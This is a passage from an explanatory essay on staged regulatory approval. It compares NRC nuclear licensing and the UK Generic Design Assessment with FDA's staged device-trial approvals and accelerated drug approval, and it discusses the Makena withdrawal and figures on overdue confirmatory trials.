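The NRC's other main route settles more questions before construction. The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) introduced a licence that combines the construction permit with the operating licence. The NRC later said it wanted to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to encourage standard designs.

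A combined licence contains inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Before construction, the company agrees how it will check the plant and what results will count as a pass. It cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

Suppose a criterion requires a cooling pump to deliver at least 200 litres of water per second. If the installed pump delivers only 190, the company must fix it or ask the NRC to change the licence. The test does not reopen the question of whether 200 was the right figure.

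The original hearing rules show how much fixing the acceptance criteria in advance narrows the final decision. The NRC explained that under its 1989 rule, an opponent could get a hearing after construction only by presenting initial evidence that the plant did not meet one or more of the criteria. Someone who thought the licence terms themselves were inadequate had to file a separate petition. Congress amended the law in 1992, so those details no longer apply, but the criteria are still fixed in advance.

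The combined licence therefore suits a design that engineers understand well, because the developer knows what it must prove and the regulator cannot easily add a requirement when the plant is nearly finished. For equipment like Kemmerer's heat exchangers, nobody can set a pass mark with much confidence until researchers understand how sodium and salt react inside them. A construction permit lets the NRC settle that question later, but it leaves the developer uncertain about what the NRC will eventually accept.

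Neither route offers much protection against a hazard that everyone has missed. A plant with a combined licence could pass every test while the hazard remained. The construction permit route at least gives the NRC a second chance to find the hazard, because it requires a full review before operation.

### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

Britain's Generic Design Assessment (GDA) reviews a reactor design before a developer builds it at a particular site. ONR assesses safety and security, while the Environment Agency assesses environmental effects. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment* describes the process as voluntary for reactor vendors, although the government expects every new-build project to use it. If the design passes, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a similar statement.

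ONR classifies shortfalls by how much they matter to that acceptance. A "regulatory issue" might prevent acceptance. ONR published two for the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. One concerned the method for designing the reactor's civil structures. A "GDA issue" can remain when ONR grants interim acceptance, but the vendor must resolve it before final acceptance. An "assessment finding" can remain after final acceptance, for the company that builds and operates the plant to address.

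In December 2011, ONR gave interim acceptance to the AP1000 and to the UK EPR, a design from the French companies EDF and Areva. The AP1000 had 51 GDA issues and the UK EPR had 31. The Engineer's *Two UK nuclear reactor plans receive interim acceptance* reported that these issues covered subjects such as internal hazards, civil engineering, fuel design and reactor chemistry.

ONR asked for a plan to resolve each issue. In its letter on the UK EPR, ONR (2011) wrote that, based on these plans, it believed all the remaining issues could be resolved. This was a forecast, much like the NRC's finding about research. But ONR's *Report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation on the Generic Design Assessment* (2011) makes clear that interim acceptance did not permit any additional construction. If the forecast proved wrong, the vendor would have lost time and design work but would not have a half-finished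 reactor.

The two designs then took very different amounts of time:

| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim acceptance | December 2011 | December 2011 |
| GDA issues | 31 | 51 |
| Pause after interim acceptance | None | About 32 months |
| Final acceptance | December 2012 | March 2017 |
| Total time to final acceptance | 12 months | 63 months |

ONR (2013) confirmed that it could grant final acceptance to the UK EPR only after closing all 31 issues. ONR (2017) likewise recorded that all 51 issues for the AP1000 had been closed.

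Most of the difference in time had a commercial cause. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse AP1000 completes GDA process in the UK* reports that Westinghouse paused the review until its majority owner, Toshiba, bought a stake in NuGeneration, a company that planned to build three AP1000s in north-west England. World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of AP1000 design advances* dates the restart to August 2014, while Nuclear Engineering International gives January 2015. Counting from August 2014, Westinghouse took about 31 months to close 51 issues, or 1.6 a month, compared with 2.6 a month for the UK EPR.

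The monthly rates are only a rough guide, because one issue can require far more work than another. For example, the last UK EPR issue to close was about keeping the design and safety documents consistent. According to ONR, other issues had changed those documents during the final phase. It makes sense that this issue closed last, because the documents could not be finalised while the design was still changing.

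The first UK EPR issue closed on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulators charged about £7.5 million for this phase, out of an estimated £32 million for the whole assessment, and that the vendors made a "significant number" of design changes. This is decent evidence that an interim approval can lead to real changes when the final approval depends on them.

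Some work remains after final acceptance. One AP1000 issue concerned the remote shutdown room, where operators can shut the reactor down if they must leave the main control room. ONR closed the issue but left the future licensee to justify the detailed design of extra displays and controls, and to show that people could safely stay in the room. ONR reasoned that these matters did not undermine the generic safety submission and required decisions from the licensee.

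That division of work was reasonable, since a vendor without a site or an operating company cannot settle every detail. But whether operators can survive in the room is an important question, and the assessment finding protects them only if someone checks the answer before they might need the room. The generic assessment has finished by then, so the check has to come from the permissions that ONR gives the licensee during the project.

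### Hold points during construction and commissioning

ONR does this with hold points, which a licensee cannot pass without ONR's consent. One comes before the first pour of safety-related concrete. A good hold point comes just before a step that would be dangerous to take or expensive to undo. Concrete hides the ground and fixes the position of a building. Loading fuel brings a large quantity of nuclear material into the plant, and starting the chain reaction creates much more radioactivity.

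A hold point, unlike a reporting requirement, stops work until the regulator consents. Kemmerer's condition on mapping bedrock will give the NRC useful information, but as the staff describe it, the company does not have to wait for NRC consent before pouring concrete. If the map showed a serious fracture, the company could easily move a building while the hole was empty, but perhaps not at all a year later.

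Regulators can also approve smaller stages of construction before the main permit. The NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) sets out a phased process for applications and approvals, and discusses whether activities such as driving piles and excavating should count as construction.

During commissioning, hold points let engineers collect evidence while the possible harm is still limited. The following sequence is an illustration, and a real plant would have many more tests:

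| Before this step | Evidence the regulator might require |
|---|---|
| Loading fuel | Pumps, valves, alarms and shutdown systems work without fuel |
| Starting the chain reaction | The fuel is in the right place and the control rods move as designed |
| Raising power above 10 per cent | Measurements of the reactor's behaviour match the predictions |
| Running at full power | Cooling and shutdown tests at partial power gave acceptable results |

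The pause at 10 per cent is useful because it lets engineers find out whether the passive cooling performs worse than calculated while there is less decay heat to remove. Decay heat is the heat that radioactive material in the fuel gives off after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown, it is roughly 6 per cent of the power the reactor had been producing, if the reactor had been running for long enough. Kemmerer's reactor is designed to produce 840 megawatts of heat, so a shutdown from full power could leave about 50 megawatts to remove, while a shutdown from 10 per cent would leave about 5.

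The low-power test doesn't prove that cooling will work at full power, and it may reveal nothing about slow damage such as corrosion. Each hold point needs a test that can expose the problem in question. It also helps if the regulator and operator agree beforehand on what result is acceptable, as they do under a combined licence. Otherwise, a disappointing measurement can lead them to argue about whether the original prediction was too cautious.

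### When the money has already been spent

A weakness of staged approval is that refusing permission at the final stage is much harder than refusing to let construction begin. By then, the developer may have spent billions, and thousands of people may depend on the project.

An early paper in the NRC's archive gives two reasons for requiring construction permits for reactors. A permit reduces the developer's risk of building a plant that cannot get a licence. Early review also protects the public, because a developer who has already spent heavily could press the regulator to license a doubtful project.

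This is a good argument for reviewing a design before construction, but it applies only to the parts the regulator reviews at that stage. Every question left for later is still exposed to the pressure that early review was meant to avoid. At Kemmerer, those questions include the earthquake risk assessment and the final design of the heat exchangers.

The pressure can arise without politics or weak regulators. If a thicker wall would avert £2 million of expected harm, Britain's gross disproportion test, with a factor of ten, makes it compulsory until it costs about £20 million. The change might cost £1 million at the design stage but £30 million after construction, when it would no longer be compulsory. A regulator could therefore apply the test honestly and still end up with a less safe plant, unless it disregarded the extra cost that the developer incurred by building too soon.

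The NRC's main reply is a legal one, that the permit does not approve the design and that section 50.35 forbids an operating licence until the Commission is satisfied with the final design. The developer proceeds at its own financial risk. The NRC staff also argue that annual reports on the sodium-salt research will help them find safety questions before the developer applies for an operating licence.

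The legal reply shows that the NRC can refuse, but not that it would. To issue the permit, the Commission had to find reasonable assurance that TerraPower would resolve the open questions and could operate the plant without undue risk. Refusing later would mean admitting that this forecast was wrong and stopping an expensive project. The annual reports are more helpful in practice, because they could lead to a design change while it is still affordable. But they help only if NRC staff can spot a problem and are willing to press the company about it. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost very senior and experienced staff.

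The British answer is stronger for the generic design, since ONR settles the GDA issues before giving final acceptance. Stopping is also much easier at that stage, as the AP1000 shows. Westinghouse had no British customer and paused the review for more than two years, with no unfinished reactor on a site. However, neither GDA case tests whether a regulator would refuse a completed plant, because both vendors were seeking acceptance of a design and eventually satisfied ONR.

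Staged permission would be properly tested if a reactor were nearly finished and its developer could not produce the evidence it had promised. The regulator would then have to refuse permission or require an expensive repair. Kemmerer could become such a case if the research goes badly, but it is far too early to know. A record with no refusals would also be hard to interpret, because good early reviews should lead developers to fix problems before the final decision.

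In the meantime, the best protection is to be selective about what can wait. Deferring a component is fairly safe if the company can replace it without rebuilding the plant, especially if there is a proven alternative. Questions about the ground, the main structure or the basic method of cooling should be answered before the work that depends on them begins. The test of what "can reasonably be left for later" should include whether the company could still afford to act on a bad answer.

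Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would let developers start building parts of a plant that have no safety significance once the NRC accepts a permit application for review, before it grants the permit. The rule would also tie the detail required in the application more closely to the findings in section 50.35. Building a turbine hall early should not make the reactor more dangerous, but the developer would have more money at risk before the NRC made its first decision about safety.

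## Limiting the number of people exposed while questions are answered

A medical device trial is easier to divide into stages than the construction of a nuclear power station. The first ten patients in a trial usually receive the same device as the next hundred, whereas a half-built reactor shows little about how the finished plant will run. Stopping a trial after ten patients also leaves no unfinished building. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on these differences when it lets a trial start before all questions about the device are answered.

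FDA must approve a trial in advance if the device poses a significant risk, as pacemakers and orthopaedic implants do. The company or doctor responsible for the trial (the sponsor) applies for an investigational device exemption (IDE), which allows doctors to test a device that FDA has not approved for that use. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must also approve the trial. For lower-risk devices, such as most daily-wear contact lenses, the board's approval is enough.

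*FDA Decisions for Investigational Device Exemption Clinical Investigations* (FDA, 19 August 2014) explains how FDA decides on these applications. The guidance is still current; FDA lists it as final and refers sponsors to it in *IDE Approval Process*. NIH Clinical Center's *FDA Responses and Meetings for IDE Submissions* sets out the same procedure. In October 2026, FDA issued a draft that would move applications to an electronic template. The Priority Review's *FDA draft would require IDE applications for device trials to come in* (2026) reports that the template has a section for answering "approval with conditions" letters, so FDA evidently means to keep sending them.

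### Thirty days to decide

The guidance is not binding. The binding rule, reproduced in eCFR's *FDA action on applications*, gives FDA 30 days from receiving an application to stop the trial. If FDA does not respond in that time, the sponsor may begin once the review board has agreed. At a British nuclear hold point, by contrast, the licensee has to wait until ONR consents.

A reviewer with doubts on day 29 therefore has to act on them. FDA can approve a trial with conditions or approve only part of it. Without these options, it would have to refuse many trials over questions that could safely wait, or approve them with those questions unresolved. Even when approval is unconditional, FDA's letter states the maximum number of US patients and trial sites.

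### Four times at which an issue can fall due

FDA sorts the problems it finds largely by when the sponsor must deal with them.

| When the issue falls due | Example | What FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| Before enrolment starts | Tests do not yet show that the device is safe enough to try in people | Disapproves the application |
| Within 45 days, while enrolment continues | A check-up late in the study needs changing | Approves with conditions |
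| Before enrolment expands | Long-term durability tests are unfinished | Approves a first stage |
| Before a marketing application | Reviewers will want a longer animal study | Attaches advice to its letter |

After a disapproval, the sponsor can answer FDA's objections whenever it is ready, and the trial can start once FDA approves the revised application.

Under an approval with conditions, the sponsor may enrol patients immediately but must answer FDA's questions within 45 days. FDA then has 30 days to reply. If something is still unresolved, FDA can approve with conditions again, which starts another 45 days. One round can take 75 days and two rounds 150, excluding extensions, and the sponsor may keep enrolling throughout. A small trial could recruit all its patients in that time. The arrangement is safe only if FDA was right that the issue could wait. FDA says it generally will not use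 these conditions for anything that needs more than 45 days to resolve.

The consent form is an exception. If it leaves out a risk, the sponsor must correct it before enrolling anyone, although FDA may check a minor correction afterwards. A late correction doesn't help a patient who has already had an operation without knowing about the risk. If the change is important enough that FDA needs to see the new wording first, FDA can refuse the application.

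A sponsor does not have to follow FDA's advice about a future marketing application. Congress changed the law in 2012 so that FDA may not refuse a trial merely because the results might not support approval of the device for sale. FDA therefore sends this advice separately. Faris (2014), in *FDA Decisions for Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Clinical Investigations*, a presentation for FDA, explained that the agency had moved it into an attachment because sponsors might mistake it for a list of requirements. Some of the advice is urgent even though it is optional, because a sponsor can run another animal study after the trial but cannot randomly assign patients who have already been treated.

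### Why FDA stopped saying "conditional approval"

FDA replaced the term "conditional approval" with "approval with conditions" to convey that it had approved the trial, which could begin without further FDA review, according to *Food and Drug Administration Decisions for Investigational Device Exemption Clinical Investigations* (2011), the notice announcing the first draft of the guidance.

The old phrase, "conditional approval," was ambiguous about when the sponsor had to meet the conditions. A hospital might reasonably have thought that approval would follow once they were met. In DOE's terms, the hospital would have been treating post-start conditions as pre-start ones.

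FDA can still stop a trial it has approved. If the sponsor fails to answer, or its answer raises a safety concern, FDA may impose a clinical hold. The sponsor then cannot enrol anyone else, and patients already in the trial should receive suitable monitoring and treatment. The legal test for a hold is whether the device poses an unreasonable risk to participants, given factors such as the investigators' qualifications, the trial's design and the patients' health. To restart, the sponsor must write to FDA with enough information to justify lifting the hold.

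FDA can also withdraw its approval if a sponsor breaks a condition, normally after offering a hearing. These powers are much stronger than a due date that an office always extends, as happened with DOE's construction conditions at Hanford. But FDA still has to choose to use them, because the guidance does not make a hold automatic when the 45 days run out.

### Approving a first stage instead of refusing

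Staged approval suits a question that will take longer than 45 days to answer but need not delay the first patients. FDA introduced it in the 2011 draft. The sponsor may propose the stages, or FDA may approve only part of the trial the sponsor requested. FDA can also attach ordinary 45-day conditions to the first stage.

FDA uses staged approval when the likely benefits justify the risk to a limited number of patients but FDA wants more evidence before exposing the rest. That evidence may come from the first patients or from laboratory tests that continue alongside the trial. To expand the trial, the sponsor submits the evidence and waits for FDA to accept it. FDA may then allow the full number of patients or only another stage.

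In one of FDA's illustrations, a trial will eventually have 300 patients, and FDA wants seven days of safety data on the first 30. It suggests approving a first stage of 50 so that the sponsor can keep enrolling while FDA reviews the data. Seven days of follow-up and up to 30 days of review come to 37 days, which the 20 extra places would cover if the trial enrolled about one patient every two days. A faster trial would have to pause enrollment. The extra places also mean that as many as 20 more people may receive the device before FDA learns of any problem in the first 30.

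FDA mostly uses staged approval for pivotal studies, the main trials meant to support an application to sell a device. It advises against staging one if the early results are likely to change the device or the outcomes being measured, because later patients would then effectively be in a different trial. A separate feasibility study, a small early trial used to develop the device, is more suitable in that case. People who are not supposed to know which patients received the device must also not learn this from the early data, since that could bias the rest of the trial.

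### FDA's three worked examples

The guidance ends with three hypothetical trials, each of a permanent implant for a serious chronic illness.

In the first example, a sponsor wants to run a feasibility study with 30 patients. FDA finds the evidence good enough for a small, closely monitored trial but has three concerns:

- The consent form omits a relevant risk.
- The follow-up plan omits an evaluation that matters for judging the device's performance but not for patients' safety.
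- FDA may need longer animal studies before it can approve a trial that exposes many more people.

FDA approves the trial on the condition that the sponsor must add the risk to the consent form before enrolling anyone and send FDA the new form within 45 days. FDA lists the missing evaluation and the animal studies in the attachment as advice. The sponsor corrects the form, adds the evaluation voluntarily, and receives unconditional approval. The animal studies can wait because only 30 people will have the implant in the meantime.

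The second example is a pivotal study with 300 patients at ten sites. The sponsor has not tested the implant's durability well enough, and the study's entry rules would admit people with severe kidney disease, for whom the implant and the trial's scans are too dangerous. FDA refuses the application. It also advises the sponsor to use a randomised control group instead of past patients, to measure the main results at six months instead of three, and to improve its safety definitions and statistical plan.

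The sponsor excludes the kidney patients, supplies more durability data and lengthens the follow-up, but keeps the comparison with past patients. FDA now thinks the implant will probably last, but wants longer laboratory tests before 300 people receive it. It approves a first stage of 50 patients at five sites. Later the sponsor agrees to a randomised control group, and FDA approves the new design but keeps the limit of 50. Two months after that, when 37 patients have enrolled, the sponsor submits good durability results and FDA allows it to enrol all 300.

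FDA was right to treat the two safety problems differently. Even a smaller trial would have been too dangerous for patients with severe kidney disease, so the sponsor had to exclude them from the start. By contrast, the evidence on durability was already favourable, and the only question was whether it was complete.

The evidence for expansion came entirely from laboratory tests, not from the 37 patients. The first stage let the trial make progress while capping the number of people who would have a faulty implant if the tests went badly. The cap would have done little to help those people, since a permanent implant may be hard to remove.

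The third example repeats the second, except that the sponsor ignores all the advice on design. FDA tells the sponsor at each stage that the trial is unlikely to support a marketing application, but still lets it enrol first 50 patients and then 300.

That result follows from the 2012 law, but it is uncomfortable. FDA states in its letters that its design recommendations "do not relate to the safety, rights or welfare of study subjects". A volunteer might disagree, because many people accept the risk of an experimental implant partly to help future patients, and a trial with a poor comparison group may help those patients very little. FDA can refuse a trial that is scientifically unsound, or whose risks exceed its benefits and the importance of what would be learned from it. However, Faris notes that a design is not "scientifically unsound" merely because it fails to support a marketing application.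 A sponsor may have good reasons to run such a trial, such as learning how a device performs before paying for a larger one. It is harder to see why that should take 300 patients, and a review board would be right to ask the sponsor to justify the number.

All three examples turn out well, so they show how FDA intends the system to work but little about what the agency does when a sponsor returns with ambiguous data.

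### What a harm-free first stage can prove

Even if none of the first 20 patients suffers a serious complication, the true complication rate could be well above zero.

If each patient has the same chance p of being harmed, the chance that all n patients escape harm is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a harm-free result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

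(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For large n it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Patients, none harmed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Seeing no complications in 20 patients is compatible with a true complication rate of about one in seven (13.9 per cent), although the rate may be far lower. If the rate were higher than 13.9 per cent, a group of 20 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of having no complications. This does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 13.9 per cent.

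A small stage can reveal common harms but often misses rare ones. If the true rate of harm is 10 per cent, the chance that none of 30 patients is harmed is only about 4 per cent. If the rate is 2 per cent, that chance is about 55 per cent, and FDA would probably see nothing wrong. Yet at that rate, about six people would be harmed in a trial of 300. Whether that is tolerable depends on the illness and the alternatives, which the formula leaves out.

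Counting harms in a very small stage can establish little by itself. In July 2026, the surgical robot maker MMI announced that FDA had let it expand a study of surgery to restore lymphatic drainage in people with Alzheimer's disease (MMI, 2026). The first stage allowed up to five patients, and FDA raised the limit to 15 after reviewing 30 days of safety data. Even if all five places had been filled and nobody had been harmed, the upper bound on the risk of harm would have been 45 per cent. After 15 harm-free patients, it would still be 18 per cent. MMI's announcement did not give the safety results. FDA presumably relied on other evidence too, as it had already authorised the robot for other uses.

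### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that patients' results are independent. They may not be if one surgeon treats everybody or all the devices come from one batch. In the extreme case, a batch harms either all of its patients or none. A hundred unharmed patients from one batch would then count as a single observation, and the upper bound on the share of harmful batches would be 95 per cent.

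It also assumes that later patients, and the people treating them, resemble the earlier ones. Sponsors have understandable reasons to begin with their best surgeons. In January 2026, FDA allowed EndoQuest Robotics to finish enrolling a 50-patient trial of a robot that removes growths from the rectum and lower colon, according to the company's *EndoQuest Receives FDA Approval to Initiate Final Stage of PARADIGM Trial*. The company described the doctors who performed the first procedures as "world-renowned pioneers". Starting with them probably protected the first patients, but these doctors may get better results than an ordinary surgeon who buys the robot later.

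The harm must also be detectable. If a device causes small strokes without obvious symptoms, and nobody scans the patients' brains, the trial will record none of them, however many occur.

The calculation covers only harm that appears during follow-up. If thirty patients are all well after seven days, the upper bound on the risk of harm within seven days is 9.5 per cent, but there is no bound on the risk that an implant will start to crack after two years. Adding patients would not help, because following even 300 people for a week cannot show what happens after two years.

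Sometimes part of the harm appears early. Suppose one-fifth of all complications occur within 30 days, and 100 patients reach that point unharmed. The upper bound on the complication rate is 3 per cent for the first 30 days but about 15 per cent for complications at any time, because the early bound has to be multiplied by five. This calculation requires knowing what fraction of complications occur early, which is usually unknown for a new device.

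Limiting enrolment can also fail to protect people when a harm is slow to appear. If a tenth of the implants will fail after two years, stopping a trial at 50 patients limits the failures to about five, compared with 30 in a trial of 300. But if FDA allows expansion after a good seven-day report, the sponsor may well have enrolled all 300 before the first implant fails. To prevent that, the pause would have to last longer than the harm takes to appear, which could be years for a long-lived implant. FDA's examples therefore rely on laboratory durability tests and long animal studies to assess how an implant will perform later in its life. Some harms will still emerge only after many people have used a device for a long time.

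## Approval first and confirming evidence later in medicines

In FDA's worked examples of staged device trials, the agency lets no more than 50 people receive an implant before it sees the evidence it asked for. FDA's accelerated approval of drugs has no such cap, so a company may sell a drug to every eligible patient before anyone has shown that it helps them live longer or feel better. The company must then run a trial to find out whether it does. That trial is a post-start condition, and an unusually important one because it tests whether the drug works.

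### Approving a drug on a substitute measure

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. In cancer, it is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Doctors can measure that within months, and they often don't need a comparison group because tumours rarely shrink by themselves. To learn whether a drug lengthens life, researchers usually have to compare it with another treatment and wait for enough patients to die, which can take years.

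FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the legal test. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". FDA also considers how severe and how rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. Instead of a surrogate, it can accept an intermediate clinical endpoint, an outcome that doctors can measure earlier than death or irreversible harm.

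The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, FDA may withdraw the approval, but the law does not require it to.

Tumour shrinkage can be a misleading surrogate for survival, because a drug's side effects might shorten as many lives as the drug lengthens. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the surrogates used in cancer trials and patients' survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. The early trials also tend to be smaller or shorter than usual, so they can miss rare or delayed harms.

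Approval makes the confirmatory trial harder to run. A patient who can get the drug on prescription has little reason to join a trial that might give her a placebo. The company can also have little incentive to run the trial, since a good result may barely change its sales, while a bad one could end them.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 based on a trial in 463 women, in which fewer of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier. FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check this.

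*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the results came out in 2019, three years after the trial should have finished. The trial had enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. The figures for the first trial come from slides FDA presented at a later hearing.

| Outcome | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | Second trial, Makena | Second trial, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
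| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Newborn illness or death (combined measure) | No reduction shown | | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The second trial therefore did not show healthier babies, and it also did not reproduce the effect on early births that had justified the approval.

FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 in 2019 to recommend withdrawal, and the agency's drug centre proposed it on 5 October 2020. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the procedure that followed. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data, but Witten mentions no comparable deadline for FDA. The company asked for a hearing after nine days. FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing, in October 2022. During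 the last of those months, Witten was settling disputes over documents and choosing advisers with the right expertise. FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal.

Covis, which by then owned Makena, agreed that the second trial had not verified any benefit to babies. It argued that the trial had enrolled lower-risk women, mostly outside the United States, and that the drug might still help those at high risk. The placebo columns do show this difference in risk. Covis wanted to keep Makena on the market for a narrower group while it ran another study.

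FDA's statisticians found no risk factor that changed the drug's effect in the first trial. In the second trial, they found no effect in any subgroup that researchers had specified in advance. Covis's favourable result came from 87 women and a new outcome measure, both chosen after the trial. Such results can easily occur by chance. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective in any one subgroup, and analysts examine 20 independent subgroups, it has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of looking effective in at least one.

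The advisers at the hearing voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified Makena's benefit and 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during further study. Some stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless, and one, Dr Ellenberg, said doctors were back where they had been before anyone studied it.

The main objection to withdrawal was that patients would lose the only approved treatment, as Christopher Zahn of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said in a comment quoted in Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). Ellenberg answered at the hearing that "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Her answer is better here, because Makena had known risks, including blood clots, and the larger trial gave no sign of a benefit to offset them. But FDA took more than three years to act on that result, and women kept receiving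 the injections in the meantime.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022, while the Makena case was still open. The new rules did not apply to Makena, but they address several of the delays in its history:

- FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- FDA can set conditions for the trial's progress, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, and may withdraw an approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.
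- The company must report on the trial about every 180 days, instead of once a year.
- To contest a withdrawal, the company gets a meeting and a written appeal in place of the old hearing, and the public may comment.

The power over timing splits the condition in two. Starting the trial becomes a pre-start condition, while the result can still come later.

In its 2025 draft guidance, FDA says it generally intends to use this power. It would count a trial as under way if the completion date is realistic, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and patients have begun to enrol. If FDA expects patients to leave the trial or not join it once the drug is on sale, it may ask for full enrolment before approval. A company can also reduce this problem by running the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease than the approval covers, since they cannot simply get the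 drug on prescription. FDA allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that cannot begin until an event such as an outbreak.

Requiring only a start date would achieve little. Researchers began enrolling women in Makena's second trial in 2009, more than a year before the approval, and still finished late. FDA's questions about the rate of enrolment and the number of active hospitals are therefore more useful than asking only whether a trial has begun. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* links trials that began before approval with faster completion, which gives some support for starting early. This is only an association, and companies with well-organised research programmes may both start and finish sooner.

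Two academics whom Craven interviewed disagreed about how much the reform would have helped with Makena. Joseph Ross of Yale thought it made such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, then at Harvard, called the new withdrawal procedures "still quite lengthy" and pointed out that FDA remains free to approve drugs on weak evidence. The reform does mostly concern what happens once FDA has accepted a surrogate.

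FDA was still working from drafts in May 2026, when Clinical Leader (2026) reported that the agency had not published final guidance to replace its broader draft of December 2024. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that under that draft FDA would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible. This limit is sensible because approving a drug on the condition of a trial that cannot be done only delays a refusal.

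Two decisions from September 2026 give some idea of current practice. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after FDA found their mid-stage data insufficient (Choudhury, *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*). A larger trial had nearly finished enrolling, so waiting will produce a more reliable answer, although patients outside the trials go without the drug until then. On 30 September, FDA withdrew its approval for one use of Zepzelca, another lung cancer drug, because the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors can still prescribe it for a different use, which FDA approved in 2025.

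### How often the evidence arrives

In 2022, the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed all 278 applications that FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2021, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Using FDA's public database as of May 2022, HHS OIG found that 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Over four years, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

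The 35 make up about a third of the applications with unfinished trials, but only 13 per cent of all the approvals. Both figures understate how often companies run late, because the count leaves out trials that finished after their deadline, as Makena's did. A study that RAPS reported on in 2023 found that half of confirmatory studies were late.

A trial can also finish without showing whether a drug benefits patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined whether cancer drugs went on to show a benefit and why FDA converted their approvals. The main group was 46 pairings of a drug with a use, approved between 2013 and 2017 so that each had at least five years of follow-up. The researchers counted a benefit only if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

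| Result after more than five years | Number of the 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a benefit | 20 | 43% |
| Showed no benefit | 19 | 41% |
| No results yet | 7 | 15% |

By then, companies or FDA had withdrawn 22 per cent of the 46, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report by the American Association for Cancer Research. Another 15 per cent were still in trials, which leaves about 29 that FDA had converted to regular approval. Only 20 had shown a benefit, so FDA must have converted at least nine that had not. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of a larger set of 48 conversions relied on surrogate measures.

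A second surrogate result can still improve the evidence. Delayed tumour growth in a large randomised trial, for example, is better evidence than tumour shrinkage in a small group without a comparison. But the confirmatory trial was required because nobody knew whether the surrogate predicted longer or better lives. Another surrogate may leave that unknown, yet FDA still records the condition as closed.

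Over the study period, the time FDA and companies took to withdraw a drug without a benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because drugs approved in 2017 had been approved less than 9.9 years before the researchers looked. The time taken to convert an accelerated approval to a regular one rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that the researchers relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, so they may have overestimated how many drugs help.

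Newer figures are less complete. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2021 in which half had converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many studies FDA ordered after approval are behind schedule or overdue, but this includes studies of devices and ordinary drug approvals. These figures can't yet show whether the 2022 reform has worked, because most of the trials they cover began under the old rules.

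HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed FDA's decisions to approve 24 drugs and found problems with three. FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed. Three drugs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that some of the later problems were visible at approval.

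### What earlier access is worth

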